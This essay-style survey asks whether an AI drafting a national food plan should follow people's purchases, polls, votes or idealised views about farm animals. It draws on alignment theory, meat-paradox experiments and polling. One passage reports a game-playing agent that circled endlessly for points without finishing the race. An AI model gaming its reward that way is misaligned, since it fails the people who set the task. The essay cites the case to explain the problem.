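# Aligning AI to prevailing human attitudes toward animals or to considered moral views

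## Which human attitudes an AI could follow

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, or as the systems ought to. The technical part of the work is training a system to reliably pursue a given goal. The other part is choosing the goal. A system's alignment target is what developers build it to follow, such as a user's instructions, the preferences of a population or a set of moral principles. The usual shorthand for this target is "human values".

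The shorthand "human values" does little harm where people's conduct, opinions and considered judgments agree, but on farm animals they do not. Most people eat meat, eggs or milk from factory farms, which raise animals indoors at high density and large scale to produce food cheaply. Yet surveys around the world show that most people find common farming practices unacceptable, even where meat consumption is high, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, a collection of statistics and articles. An AI that follows "human values" on farm animals must follow some of these attitudes at the expense of others.

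Suppose a government asks an AI system to draft a thirty-year national food plan "in line with what citizens value". The plan will cover farm subsidies, permits for new animal sheds, import rules, school meals and public funding for research on meat substitutes. Before it can write the chapter on livestock, the AI must first decide what citizens value, and there are several possible answers.

### The scale of factory farming

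People slaughtered 85.4 billion land animals for food in 2023, about 1.8% more than in 2022, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Such counts leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

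Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight, so researchers have to convert tonnes into individuals using estimated average weights. Fishcount, a project that does this, estimates that about 133 billion farmed fish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. Its estimate for farmed crustaceans is 630 billion, with a range of 310 to 950 billion.

No official body tracks what share of these animals live on factory farms, and the term has no agreed definition. The best figures are for the United States and come from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains that the institute compared the number of animals per farm in the national agricultural census with the official size thresholds for a "concentrated animal feeding operation", a farm that confines many animals for at least 45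 days a year. A medium-sized operation has between 300 and 999 cows, or between 37,500 and 124,999 chickens. By this method, 99% of all American livestock and 75% of cows lived on factory farms in 2022. The thresholds are based on the number of animals, not floor space, so the method identifies large farms, and crowding can only be inferred.

Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimate in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* that 74% of the world's farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms. Our World in Data puts the combined share at 94%. These figures count animals alive at one moment, including about 23 billion of 31 billion land animals. Factory farms probably account for more than 74% of the land animals slaughtered in a year, because meat chickens, the land animals most likely to be farmed intensively, mostly die within two months and are replaced.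 World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025) gives a figure of 76 billion factory-farmed animals for 2020, which is consistent with this, though it is a campaigning charity's own estimate.

All of the global estimates are uncertain. Anthis and Anthis warn that their figure for land animals relies on Worldwatch Institute data whose method is unclear. Fish make up about 78% of farmed animals in their estimate, so the increase from 74% to 94% depends almost entirely on the assumption that fish farms are factory farms. The estimates also depend on how factory farming is defined. In the spreadsheet behind the estimate, *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates (Animals Alive at Present)*, the share for laying hens is 97.5%, which includes the 7.8% of hens that live in barns without cages. Someone who defines factory farms by their use of cages would exclude those hens. Still, no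 plausible correction would make intensive farming a minority practice, and leaving it out of a national food plan in effect approves it.

### Six alignment targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper written at the AI company DeepMind, lists six things an AI could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (called "ideal" in the abstract), interests and values. Later work on alignment has often borrowed this list. Gabriel mainly considers the simple case of one person and one AI system, and moves from each target to the next by finding a fault in the earlier one.

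An AI that follows instructions does what a person tells it to do, but the problem is that it takes them literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. An AI that follows expressed intentions is better because it does what the person means. But people's intentions can be harmful or based on ignorance, and an AI that works fast and alone will meet situations about which nobody has formed an intention. For example, the ministers who ordered the food plan may never have thought about hens.

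An AI could follow people's revealed preferences, which it would infer from their behaviour. Economists have long studied such data, and there is plenty of it. Gabriel's first objection is that any observed behaviour would be the best choice under many different sets of goals, a technical problem that Ng and Russell named "degeneracy" in 2000. For example, a shopper who buys the cheapest chicken every week may be indifferent to chickens, may care about them but be short of money, or may believe that the bird lived outdoors. Her receipts would be identical in all three cases, so the AI would need separate assumptions about how rational and well informed she is to choose between them.

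His other objections are moral. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and they adapt their wishes to the circumstances they are used to. Factory farming raises a somewhat different problem, because the purchase harms an animal that buys nothing. Even if an economist adds up every consumer's revealed preferences and weighs all consumers equally, the chicken's interests count only insofar as some consumer pays to protect them.

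Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. Following them excludes choices that rest on ignorance, but the AI can no longer simply observe what people prefer, because someone has to design a way to correct those preferences. Gabriel, citing David Hume, also points out that full information is compatible with any goal, including a cruel one. A person could know everything about how broiler chickens are kept and still buy the meat.

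The fifth target, interests or well-being, is what is objectively best for the person in matters such as health, nutrition, security and social relationships. For the food plan, the AI would judge meat by how it affects the people who eat it. However, a person's interests are not an attitude, and a system that served them could disregard everything citizens think about animals. Gabriel finds the target incomplete because it needs a further principle to determine whose interests count, and he asks whether those of nonhuman animals do.

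The last target is values, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Gabriel prefers this target, partly because moral principles can combine respect for people's wishes with limits on harm, and partly because they can cover things the other targets miss, such as animal welfare. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that alignment work in practice relied heavily on human preferences, but that researchers were coming to agree that revealed preferences are not enough. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment as a two-way process between people and AI, adopts human values as its main goal, citing Gabriel.

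Aligning an AI to values still leaves open which beliefs about factory farming it should follow. Gabriel concedes that an AI can only follow beliefs about value, since nobody has access to value itself. A society's moral beliefs about pigs might be those its members report in polls, those they write into law, or those they would reach after careful thought. Gabriel argues that because people can be mistaken, studying what they already do or believe cannot by itself establish what an AI ought to do. He leaves open which values the AI should follow and who has the right to pick them.

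### How animals entered the discussion

Early statements of principle for AI contained little about animals. Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, found that the Asilomar Principles, a well-known list by AI researchers, refer only to human values and human dignity. A sentence in the draft ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI extended the avoidance of harm to the environment and animals, but the group cut it from the final version. Gabriel's paper raises the question of animals, but the procedures it examines for choosing principles (agreement on human rights, a hypothetical contract, voting) all consult people.

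Ziesche argued that aligning AI with human values alone would be speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. He proposed replacing the person with the animal in Gabriel's definitions. A hen's revealed preferences would then be what she approaches or avoids, and bodily measures such as signs of stress would be evidence of her well-being. He wanted AI systems to get the raw data on animal behaviour and physiology and draw their own conclusions, rather than have humans speak for the animals, because many humans eat animals and so have a stake in the answer.

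This would remove one source of bias, but a moral judgment would still be needed. Gabriel's point about human data also applies to hens, because measuring their stress does not settle how much stress is acceptable for the sake of cheap eggs. Ziesche recognised this difficulty and left open how an AI should combine the interests of humans with those of all other animals.

Which human attitudes an AI should follow is a separate question from whether animals' own interests should count in alignment, and it arises whatever one thinks about the moral status of animals. An AI could still take animals into account indirectly, because some people care about them. Gabriel observes that an AI that follows the preferences of people alive now will protect future generations to the extent that living people care about them. He thinks this is too weak a basis for protecting people in the distant future.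 Relying on people's concern for animals has the same weakness, since it protects the species that people happen to like, for as long as they like them.

Someone who believes that pigs have no moral claims still has to say what an AI should do when citizens object to how farmers keep them. If someone is instead certain that factory farming is a grave wrong, they have to say whether an AI may act on that certainty in a country whose citizens keep buying the products.

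### Six attitudes and the plans they would produce

The government's phrase "what citizens value" could refer to at least six attitudes. Revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, are the easiest to measure. To follow them, the AI would take decades of sales data, adjust them for income and population, and plan enough sheds, feed and slaughter capacity to meet expected demand at the lowest price. The plan would include better conditions for animals only to the extent that shoppers already pay extra for them.

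Stated concern, or stated preference, is what people say they want or approve of, for instance in a poll. A plan based on it would phase out the practices that most citizens call unacceptable. But poll respondents don't have to pay for the changes they support, so the AI would have to guess how much egg prices could rise before people complained.

Votes, like stated concern, express citizens' judgment about how farming should be done, but the result of a vote binds everyone. A voter helps set the rule for every box of eggs in the shop, whereas a shopper chooses one box and knows that the choice changes almost nothing. The AI would derive legal minimum standards from votes. It would then have to decide whether a vote on hens is evidence of how people think pigs should be treated, and whether this year's result should still govern farming 25 years later.

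An AI that follows informed preferences has to predict what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. It might recommend that the government show a sample of citizens how farm animals live and what the alternatives would cost, and then plan as if the whole public had seen the same material. Opinions could shift either way. Footage from a shed may turn people against cheap chicken, though some may change their minds again when they see a table of food prices. Whoever selects the facts therefore has a good deal of influence over the plan.

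A reflective view is what a person would hold after weighing the arguments and making their beliefs consistent. It goes further than informed preference because reflection can change a person's aims as well as their factual beliefs. A citizen who thinks it wrong to confine a dog in a narrow crate for life, but accepts this for a sow, could resolve the conflict by objecting to both or by deciding that she had been sentimental about dogs. If most citizens came to object to both, the plan might close the country's factory farms well within thirty years. If most decided they had been sentimental about dogs, it might keep the farms and drop some of the rules that now protect pets.

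Extrapolated volition is the most idealised option. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. A food plan based on this could include measures that almost no living citizen supports.

An AI can consult sales figures for behaviour, polls for stated concern and election results for votes. There are no such records of informed preferences, reflective views or extrapolated volition, so an AI that claimed to follow them would be acting on its own forecast of what people would think. That is a reason to begin with the records, but following sales figures would lead to a different food plan than following polls. The AI cannot tell from either source alone whether shoppers are failing to live up to their opinions or never held them very seriously.

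## What people do and what they say: the meat paradox

Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) describe people who like animals and dislike seeing them harmed, but make meat central to their diet. Many of them treat other animals very well. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) note that Americans were spending $43 billion a year on their pets while the country slaughtered nine billion land animals a year for food.

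"Paradox" is a slightly strong word, because a person can like cows and eat beef without contradiction. Someone who thinks farmers may kill animals but must treat them decently can eat meat with a clear conscience if the animal lived well. But buying meat from a factory farm conflicts with that belief.

Psychologists have tried to find out whether buyers feel this conflict and suppress it, which would make their purchases a poor guide to what they value.

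### Experiments on denying animals' minds

The usual explanation of how people live with the conflict is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions. A meat eater can relieve this discomfort by giving up meat or by coming to believe that cows don't suffer much.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian tested the second possibility in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010). They gave participants dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked how much moral concern people owe to animals and what mental states a cow has. The beef eaters felt less obligation towards animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered their ratings of the mental states a cow needs to suffer, though only indirectly.

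Bastian and colleagues followed this with three studies of Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain and planning. The more mind the students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). These correlations compare animals with one another, such as prawns with dolphins, so they don't show whether people who credit animals in general with richer minds eat less meat.

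The second study looked for a motive by showing 66 meat-eating students a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep, both standing in grass. They read that one animal would move to other paddocks to graze and the other would go to an abattoir to be killed and butchered. The students attributed less mind to the animal going to the abattoir, although neither the picture nor the text gave any evidence about its abilities.

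Every student rated the grazing animal first, so some of the drop could come from fatigue or a habit of marking the second animal lower. But 57 vegetarians who did the same task gave both animals nearly the same rating (5.06 and 5.07), which counts against these explanations. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the vegetarians separately, near a vegetarian restaurant.

In the third study, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep, did an unrelated task for about twenty minutes, and then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Half expected to eat that meat afterwards, and half expected to eat apples. Both foods were on the table as they wrote. When the students then rated the animal they were writing about, those expecting meat gave it 4.03, compared with 4.31 for the animal they had rated at the start. Among those expecting apples, the rating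 hardly changed (4.40 to 4.38). Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly fewer unpleasant feelings, as the dissonance account predicts.

In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies, but not the third, with a larger sample of 959 American meat eaters. They registered their methods in advance and reproduced both results. When they compared participants rather than animals, they found that people who saw more mind in animals overall were barely less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06).

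In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) changed the procedure by first having participants choose a meat dish to cook during the following week. In one experiment, they varied the order of the descriptions, which addresses the weakness mentioned above, and showed some participants a picture of the slaughter itself.

| Study | Meat eaters | Reminder of slaughter | Mind rating without it (1–7) | With it | Drop |
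|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | Text | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | Text | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | Picture and text | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 117 | Picture and text | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 115 | Text | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

All but the last of these drops are statistically significant, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

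The evidence that dissonance causes people to deny animals' minds is weaker. If people do this to protect themselves from guilt, those who care most about animals should do it most. In their first study, Tan and colleagues measured empathy with animals and a sense of solidarity with them, and neither predicted who would deny animals' minds more. Denying minds was linked to feeling better in their second study, but the link was not significant in the first.

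Bastian and colleagues themselves doubt that most people feel dissonance every time they eat a steak. They suggest that repeated discomfort over a lifetime may gradually change how people see the animals they eat, so that eating meat troubles them less. An experiment that measures change over half an hour would miss most of such an effect.

### The reasons people give

People also deal with the conflict by justifying what they eat. Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015), in *Rationalizing meat consumption*, asked 176 meat-eating students at an American university for three reasons why it is "OK" to eat meat. They classed 83% of the answers as saying that meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice, which they call the 4Ns. In a second sample of 107 American adults, the share was 91%. Lancaster University (2015), where Piazza works, gives the examples "I was raised eating meat" for "normal" and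 "It's delicious" for "nice".

Piazza and colleagues then wrote a questionnaire to measure how strongly people agree with the four justifications. Those who agreed more ate meat more often, felt moral concern for fewer kinds of animal and thought cows had less mental capacity. Among 57 meat eaters in one study, those who agreed more felt less guilty about their diet (a correlation of −0.40). The researchers take this as a sign that the justifications relieve guilt.

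The correlation would look the same if causation ran the other way. Someone who has always believed that people need meat has no reason to feel guilty about eating it, and would agree with the questionnaire's statements just as readily as someone making excuses. The instruction to explain why eating meat is acceptable also prompts people to defend it, and gives them no chance to say they think it is wrong but eat it anyway.

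One comparison hints at rationalising. When people had to come up with their own reasons for eating meat, the most common was that it is "necessary". Yet when a later group rated statements of all four kinds, they agreed most with "nice" (5.02 out of 7) and least with "necessary" (4.16). People may give a weightier reason than pleasure when they have to defend themselves. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different groups of people.

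### Three readings of the conflict

An AI that sees both the purchases and the professed concern could interpret them in three ways. The first is that behaviour shows what people really value, and what they say is weak evidence. Telling a pollster that hens should live better requires no sacrifice, whereas a shopper who pays more for eggs has less to spend on other things. People also make this choice several times a week for decades, so it is hard to dismiss as a lapse.

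This reading leads to conclusions that hardly anyone believes. If purchases settle what people want, then a smoker who has bought a packet a day for twenty years and has tried to quit five times doesn't want to quit, and a doctor who helps her to stop is working against her values.

Purchases don't show everything a person wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of a second-order desire, a desire about which of one's desires to act on, explains why. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving, but her purchases show only the craving.

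There is also evidence that people's concern for animals is sincere. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye*, which adapts the 4Ns questionnaire for Turkish speakers, notes that meat eaters like farm animals less than other people do but still have a positive attitude towards them on average. If meat eaters were indifferent, they would have no motive to rate a cow lower after learning that it was going to the abattoir. The lower ratings therefore suggest some concern, but the drops are too small to show much about how strong it is.

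On the second reading, a person's stated concern reflects what they value, and their behaviour fails to live up to it. Three kinds of failure could be involved. Weakness of will (akrasia) means knowingly acting against one's own judgment. Habit means acting with hardly any judgment at all. Shops make this easy, because meat marketing tends to avoid any reference to live animals, according to *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*. Motivated reasoning means adjusting one's judgment to permit what one already wanted to do, and the mind-denial experiments are evidence for this. Some people also avoid learning how farmers keep animals, which helps sustain both the habit and the motivated reasoning.

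If meat eaters resembled the smoker, they would want to be free of their appetite for meat. Some do, including people who have cut down and feel bad about lapses. Meat eaters also tend to admire people who abstain. Piazza and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruby and Heine in which meat eaters rated a person as more virtuous if that person ate no meat. But people can admire someone, such as a volunteer firefighter, without wanting to be like them.

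The comparison with smoking also fails for a more basic reason. The smoker can get what she wants only by not smoking. Most people who object to factory farming object to how the animals live, and a law or a better farm could fix that without requiring people to give up chicken. They needn't wish to lose their appetite for meat, so an AI would be wrong to infer from their concern that they secretly want to be vegetarians.

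Second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have, don't always favour the animals. A farmer's son might pity the pigs on slaughter day but wish he didn't, because he wants to take over the farm. An AI that always sided with second-order desires would help a smoker who wants to lose his craving to quit, but it would also help the farmer's son to stop feeling pity. Someone who thinks the AI should protect the son's pity needs a reason for valuing it that doesn't come from the son's own ranking of his desires.

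The third reading is that people value both eating meat and animals' welfare, and these values conflict. A shopper who enjoys chicken, has a limited budget and would like chickens to live well accepts somewhat worse lives for them so that she can afford the meat. She is no more mistaken than a parent who loves her children but works late. This reading explains how people can be firmly committed to eating meat and still feel guilty about it. It also suggests a different food plan, in which the AI would look for ways to reduce the conflict, such as funding research on meat substitutes or making meat from better-kept animals cheaper.

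Someone must still decide how much each value counts. If the AI infers this from what people buy, the third reading leads to the same plan as the first. There is also a moral objection to weighing the two values against each other. People usually think one may not be cruel for the sake of pleasure, so a person who calls a farming practice cruel may be denying that cheap chicken could make up for it.

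Of the three, the third probably describes the largest group of meat eaters, since many report concern and few seem to want to lose their taste for meat. The second fits a minority well. Some people no doubt care so little that the first is true of them. An AI would need to know how many people belong to each group, and the obvious way to find out is to study their choices more closely.

### Why choices alone cannot settle it

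More data about people's choices won't show which reading is right, for a reason Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches someone act and infers their reward function, which scores how good each action is by that person's own standards.

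The difficulty is that people don't always act on their goals sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by two unknowns. One is the reward function *R*. The other is the planner *p*, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's rationality, bias and habit. Together they produce the person's policy *π*, a complete list of what she would do in each situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

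The AI sees only the person's policy *π* and has to recover their reward function *R*. The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof defines a planner that produces *π* whatever the person wants. So behaviour alone can't rule out any set of goals.

Suppose a free-range chicken normally costs £3 more than a standard one, but only £1 more in a sale. A shopper always buys the standard chicken at the normal price and the free-range one in a sale. Let *v* be what the bird's better life is worth to her in pounds, and let *b* be the fraction of that value that influences her at the shelf. She buys free-range whenever *b* × *v* exceeds the price gap, so her purchases show that *b* × *v* is between £1 and £3. All of the following pairs of *b* and *v* fit.

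| Value of the better life (*v*) | Influence at the shelf (*b*) | *b* × *v* | What the pair means |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 1 | £2 | She cares a little and chooses exactly as she wishes |
| £20 | 0.1 | £2 | She cares a lot, but the price in front of her drives out most of the concern |
| −£2 | −1 | £2 | She would prefer the bird to have a worse life, and reliably acts against her own wishes |

The food plan depends on which pair is true. Suppose a law requiring free-range conditions would add £5 to the price of a chicken. The law would cost her more than it is worth to her if the first pair is true, but it would be a bargain if the second is. Even if the AI ran a thousand sales at different prices and measured *b* × *v* to the penny, it could not work out *b* or *v* separately.

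The previous section mentioned an older problem, that any behaviour is the best choice under many sets of goals. Researchers can reduce that ambiguity by observing a rational person in many different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem comes from not knowing how rational the person is, so it may remain however many situations the AI observes. Even if the AI can predict everything the person will do, as they assume, the person's goals are still undetermined. The AI also can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss.

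The paper's main argument is that Occam's razor, the scientific principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't help the AI rule out the third pair, even if that pair seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, since the program only needs to flip two signs. The explanation that a shopper wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always fails to get it, is therefore about as simple as the one we would normally give.

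Some of the simplest explanations of all are useless ones. On one of them the person has no goals and just does what she does. On another she wants precisely the actions she takes, and takes them because she wants them. A believable account, with ordinary human wants and a list of ordinary human biases, needs a longer program. (The result depends on the programming language, and the paper argues for it in "reasonable" languages without being able to define those exactly.)

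The explanation that people's actions exactly match what they want is very close to the first reading of the meat paradox. Economists who treat purchases as a measure of value have in effect set *b* to 1. This assumption may be sensible for many goods, but no amount of sales data could confirm it.

### What assumptions about bias take for granted

Critics may answer that psychologists know a good deal about how people go wrong, and that an AI could use this knowledge to narrow the possible interpretations of people's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who assumed that people may plan too short-sightedly or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and then estimated a person's biases and preferences together. This works better than treating mistakes as random. If a shopper makes the same mistake every week, a system that treats mistakes as random will infer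 that she likes the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are needed. They call them "normative assumptions" because they determine what counts as a mistake and can't be learned from observation. Saying that a smoker gives too much weight to immediate pleasure assumes that the person who regrets it tomorrow is the better judge. Most people accept this about smoking, but not about every pleasure that someone later regrets.

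For the shopper, the AI would need a normative assumption that fixes *b*. The least controversial candidate would correct motivated denial of animals' minds. It presupposes only that beliefs about a cow should follow the evidence, and a cow's capacity for pain doesn't depend on whether it is going to a paddock or an abattoir. But the measured effect is about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Correcting it might justify setting *b* a little below 1, but would fall far short of justifying 0.1 unless a lifetime of eating meat distorts beliefs far more than a brief laboratory session does, which nobody has measured.

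A stronger assumption is that people mean what they say about animals. The AI could then use polls to estimate *v* and purchases to estimate *b*. But answering a poll is also a behavior. Respondents may want to seem kind, just as shoppers may want to save money, so the AI needs a theory of how answers relate to values before it can learn anything from them. The same is true of votes. Some people vote for farming standards that they don't pay for when they shop. This vote-buy gap could mean that they express their real values when they vote, or that voting lets them feel generous with little sacrifice.

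The strongest assumption would be that a chicken's suffering should count for more than the pleasure of eating it. That would settle the matter, but it is a moral conclusion about factory farming, and an AI that started from it would no longer be finding out what the shopper values.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer some hope that an AI might learn to use the normative assumptions people share. People must share some, because they regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. Smoking suits this approach because smokers, their families and their doctors mostly agree on what the mistake is. With meat, people disagree on the assumption the AI needs. A vegetarian may say that the shopper is suppressing her compassion, while a livestock farmer may say that her compassion is too weak to outweigh the price. To choose a value for *b*, the AI has to side with one of them. It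 can at least tell the ministers which value it chose and how the plan would change with another, so that they can argue about the assumption openly.

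## What people vote for: polls and ballots on factory farming

Someone who buys the cheapest eggs can still vote to take them off the shelves, because a vote sets the rule for everyone. People make a similar judgment when they answer a poll about a ban, but their answers don't change the law. Polls and votes both suggest much more concern for farm animals than sales figures do, though support in polls depends heavily on how the question is worded.

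### Polls on banning factory farming

For the Sentience Institute's *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, Anthis (2017) asked 1,094 American adults how much they agreed with statements about farming and food. Among those who gave an opinion, 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, 47.4% a ban on slaughterhouses and 32.5% a ban on all animal farming. Anthis had registered his predictions in advance, and support for the slaughterhouse and animal farming bans was above the range he had thought likely.

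These percentages leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". Counting those people lowers support for bans to 42% for factory farming, 43% for slaughterhouses and 30% for animal farming, according to *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, an analysis of the poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The supporters also include people who only "somewhat" agreed.

The answers are hard to reconcile. Closing slaughterhouses would end nearly all meat production, so it is almost as drastic as ending animal farming, yet support for it was 15 points higher. It was also about as popular as a ban on factory farming, which would leave pasture farms open. In the same poll, 97.5% agreed that eating animals is "a personal choice, and nobody has the right to tell me" what to do about it, so nearly everyone who wanted to close slaughterhouses must have agreed with that too.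 A person can consistently resent lectures about their diet and want a law against cruel farming, but it is much harder to defend meat as a personal choice while wanting to close every slaughterhouse.

Norwood and Murray (2018), at Oklahoma State University, found the slaughterhouse figure implausible, so they repeated the poll in the *Food Demand Survey*. They put almost identical questions to at least 1,000 Americans, and 47% supported banning slaughterhouses. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that they could not eat meat without them. About 27% said they had not. Counting those people as opponents lowers support to 34%.

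Later polls gave similar results. In the 2021 wave of the *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022), 52.7% supported banning factory farming, 49.1% supported banning slaughterhouses and 38.8% supported banning animal farming, again among people with an opinion. The survey's overall index of opposition to animal farming showed no significant trend since 2017. By 2025 the institute had run six waves with 7,165 participants (Anthis and Ladak, 2026, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*). A separate survey, Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*, found 45% support for a factory farming ban in the United States and 56% in the United Kingdom.

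So Americans reliably give these answers, but that doesn't establish what they mean by them. As Rethink Priorities points out, if many people who eat meat said yes to "Are you a vegetarian?", asking again would produce the same misleading result. To find out what respondents mean, researchers have to change the question.

### Why support falls when the question changes

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may have distorted the 2017 poll because most of the statements ran in the same direction. Anthis used few reversed statements for fear of confusing people, and acknowledged that this might have been a mistake. The survey now includes at least one, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", according to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026). A pollster can learn very little about the views of someone who agrees with both that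 statement and "I support a ban on slaughterhouses".

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The survey asked about the bans only after presenting statements about respondents' discomfort with the food industry and animals' capacity for pain. Norwood and Murray thought this might make people sound less favourable to meat than they are, and that opening with a statement such as "Meat is a healthy food" would have produced different answers.

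In *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, Britton and Norwood (2022) later tested a version of this idea. They hypothesized that asking about ideals brings out a person's "ideal self", which then affects the next answer because the person doesn't want to look like a hypocrite. They found this effect only in some cases, and it was small. Question order therefore probably explains only a little of the support for bans.

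Reminding people of the consequences made more difference. In the same study, some participants saw the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", while others saw a version that added "and will stop eating meat". In a rough tabulation of part of the data, which Norwood could not confirm, 26% agreed with the short version and 18% with the longer one, while disagreement rose from 37% to 58%. Many people had no opinion on the short version, so agreement fell further among those who took a side, from 42% to 24%.

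Rethink Priorities tried to make the question more like a real political decision. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to ban slaughterhouses. They also read a short definition of a slaughterhouse and the case for each side. Supporters of the ban said killing animals is wrong and no method is humane. Opponents said people have a right to eat meat, and that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable. Some respondents also had to explain their answer.

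| Poll on a slaughterhouse ban | What respondents faced | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | A bare statement | 43% |
| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | A bare statement | 47% |
| Norwood and Murray, adjusted | The same, minus supporters who had not understood it | 34% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | A definition and arguments | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | A definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 8% |
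| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | A definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 16% |

The two July figures come from groups of only 350 people each, and their margins of error overlap (11% to 35% without the request for reasons, 4% to 14% with it). The last figure is more reliable because 2,698 people took part. In that survey, 68% opposed the ban.

Misunderstanding accounts for about 13 of the 47 points in the Oklahoma survey, and probably more, since few people like to admit they just supported something they didn't understand. Much of the remaining fall in support probably comes from agreement bias and from low-stakes answers, where people express a general dislike of slaughter because the question will never affect them. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Rethink Priorities changed the definition, the arguments and the available answers at once, so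 its experiment can't separate the causes.

The 16% figure may also be too low. The argument for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, which most meat eaters presumably reject. It left out how the animals live, while opponents could call current practices humane. Rethink Priorities concedes that other arguments might have produced other results. Even so, 16% is well above the share of Norwood and Murray's respondents in the same country who called themselves vegetarian or vegan, which was about 5.5%.

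These experiments all concerned slaughterhouses. Support for banning factory farming might hold up better, because people can want to end factory farming and still expect to eat meat. But such a ban would affect far more of the food supply than many respondents may realise. By the estimate given earlier, 99% of American livestock live on factory farms, yet 58% of those with an opinion in the 2017 poll thought most farmed animals are treated well. Some supporters may therefore have pictured a law against a few bad farms.

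People condemn particular practices more readily than they support bans. Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices* reports on a Faunalytics survey of 1,049 Americans, in which between 71% and 85% disapproved of common practices. An AI drafting the food plan could conclude from the polls that most people dislike how farmers keep animals, but not that half the country has decided to give up cheap meat.

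### Binding votes

A referendum avoids some of these problems, because both sides can campaign and the result becomes law for the people who voted.

In 2008, 63% of California voters backed a ban on small cages for laying hens, according to the agricultural economist Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* In 2018, 61% voted for Proposition 12, according to Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*. It took effect in January 2022 and bans the sale of all eggs from caged hens. Neither measure stopped anyone from eating eggs. Because Proposition 12 covers every egg sold in the state, farmers elsewhere can't undercut Californian farmers there by keeping hens in cages.

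Proposals to restrict slaughter have been less successful. In November 2022, voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, rejected a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city limits by 52% to 48%. Rethink Priorities quotes an observer who said that the campaigners for the ban just didn't want a slaughterhouse nearby and had no objection to one outside the city. South Dakota is also in the region where Ladak and Anthis found the least opposition to animal farming. An AI would therefore have misread the vote if it had counted the 48% as concern for animals.

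The most sweeping proposal was Oregon's petition IP28, which its sponsors called the PEACE Act. It would have removed exemptions from the state's animal cruelty laws, making it a crime to hunt, fish or intentionally injure an animal, except in self-defence or good veterinary practice. It would also have set up a Humane Transition Fund, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Remove Animal Cruelty Exceptions Initiative (2026)*. No earlier animal measure had tried to outlaw hunting, fishing, slaughter for food and livestock farming together, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 will be the first even-numbered year since 1966 without an initiative* (2026).

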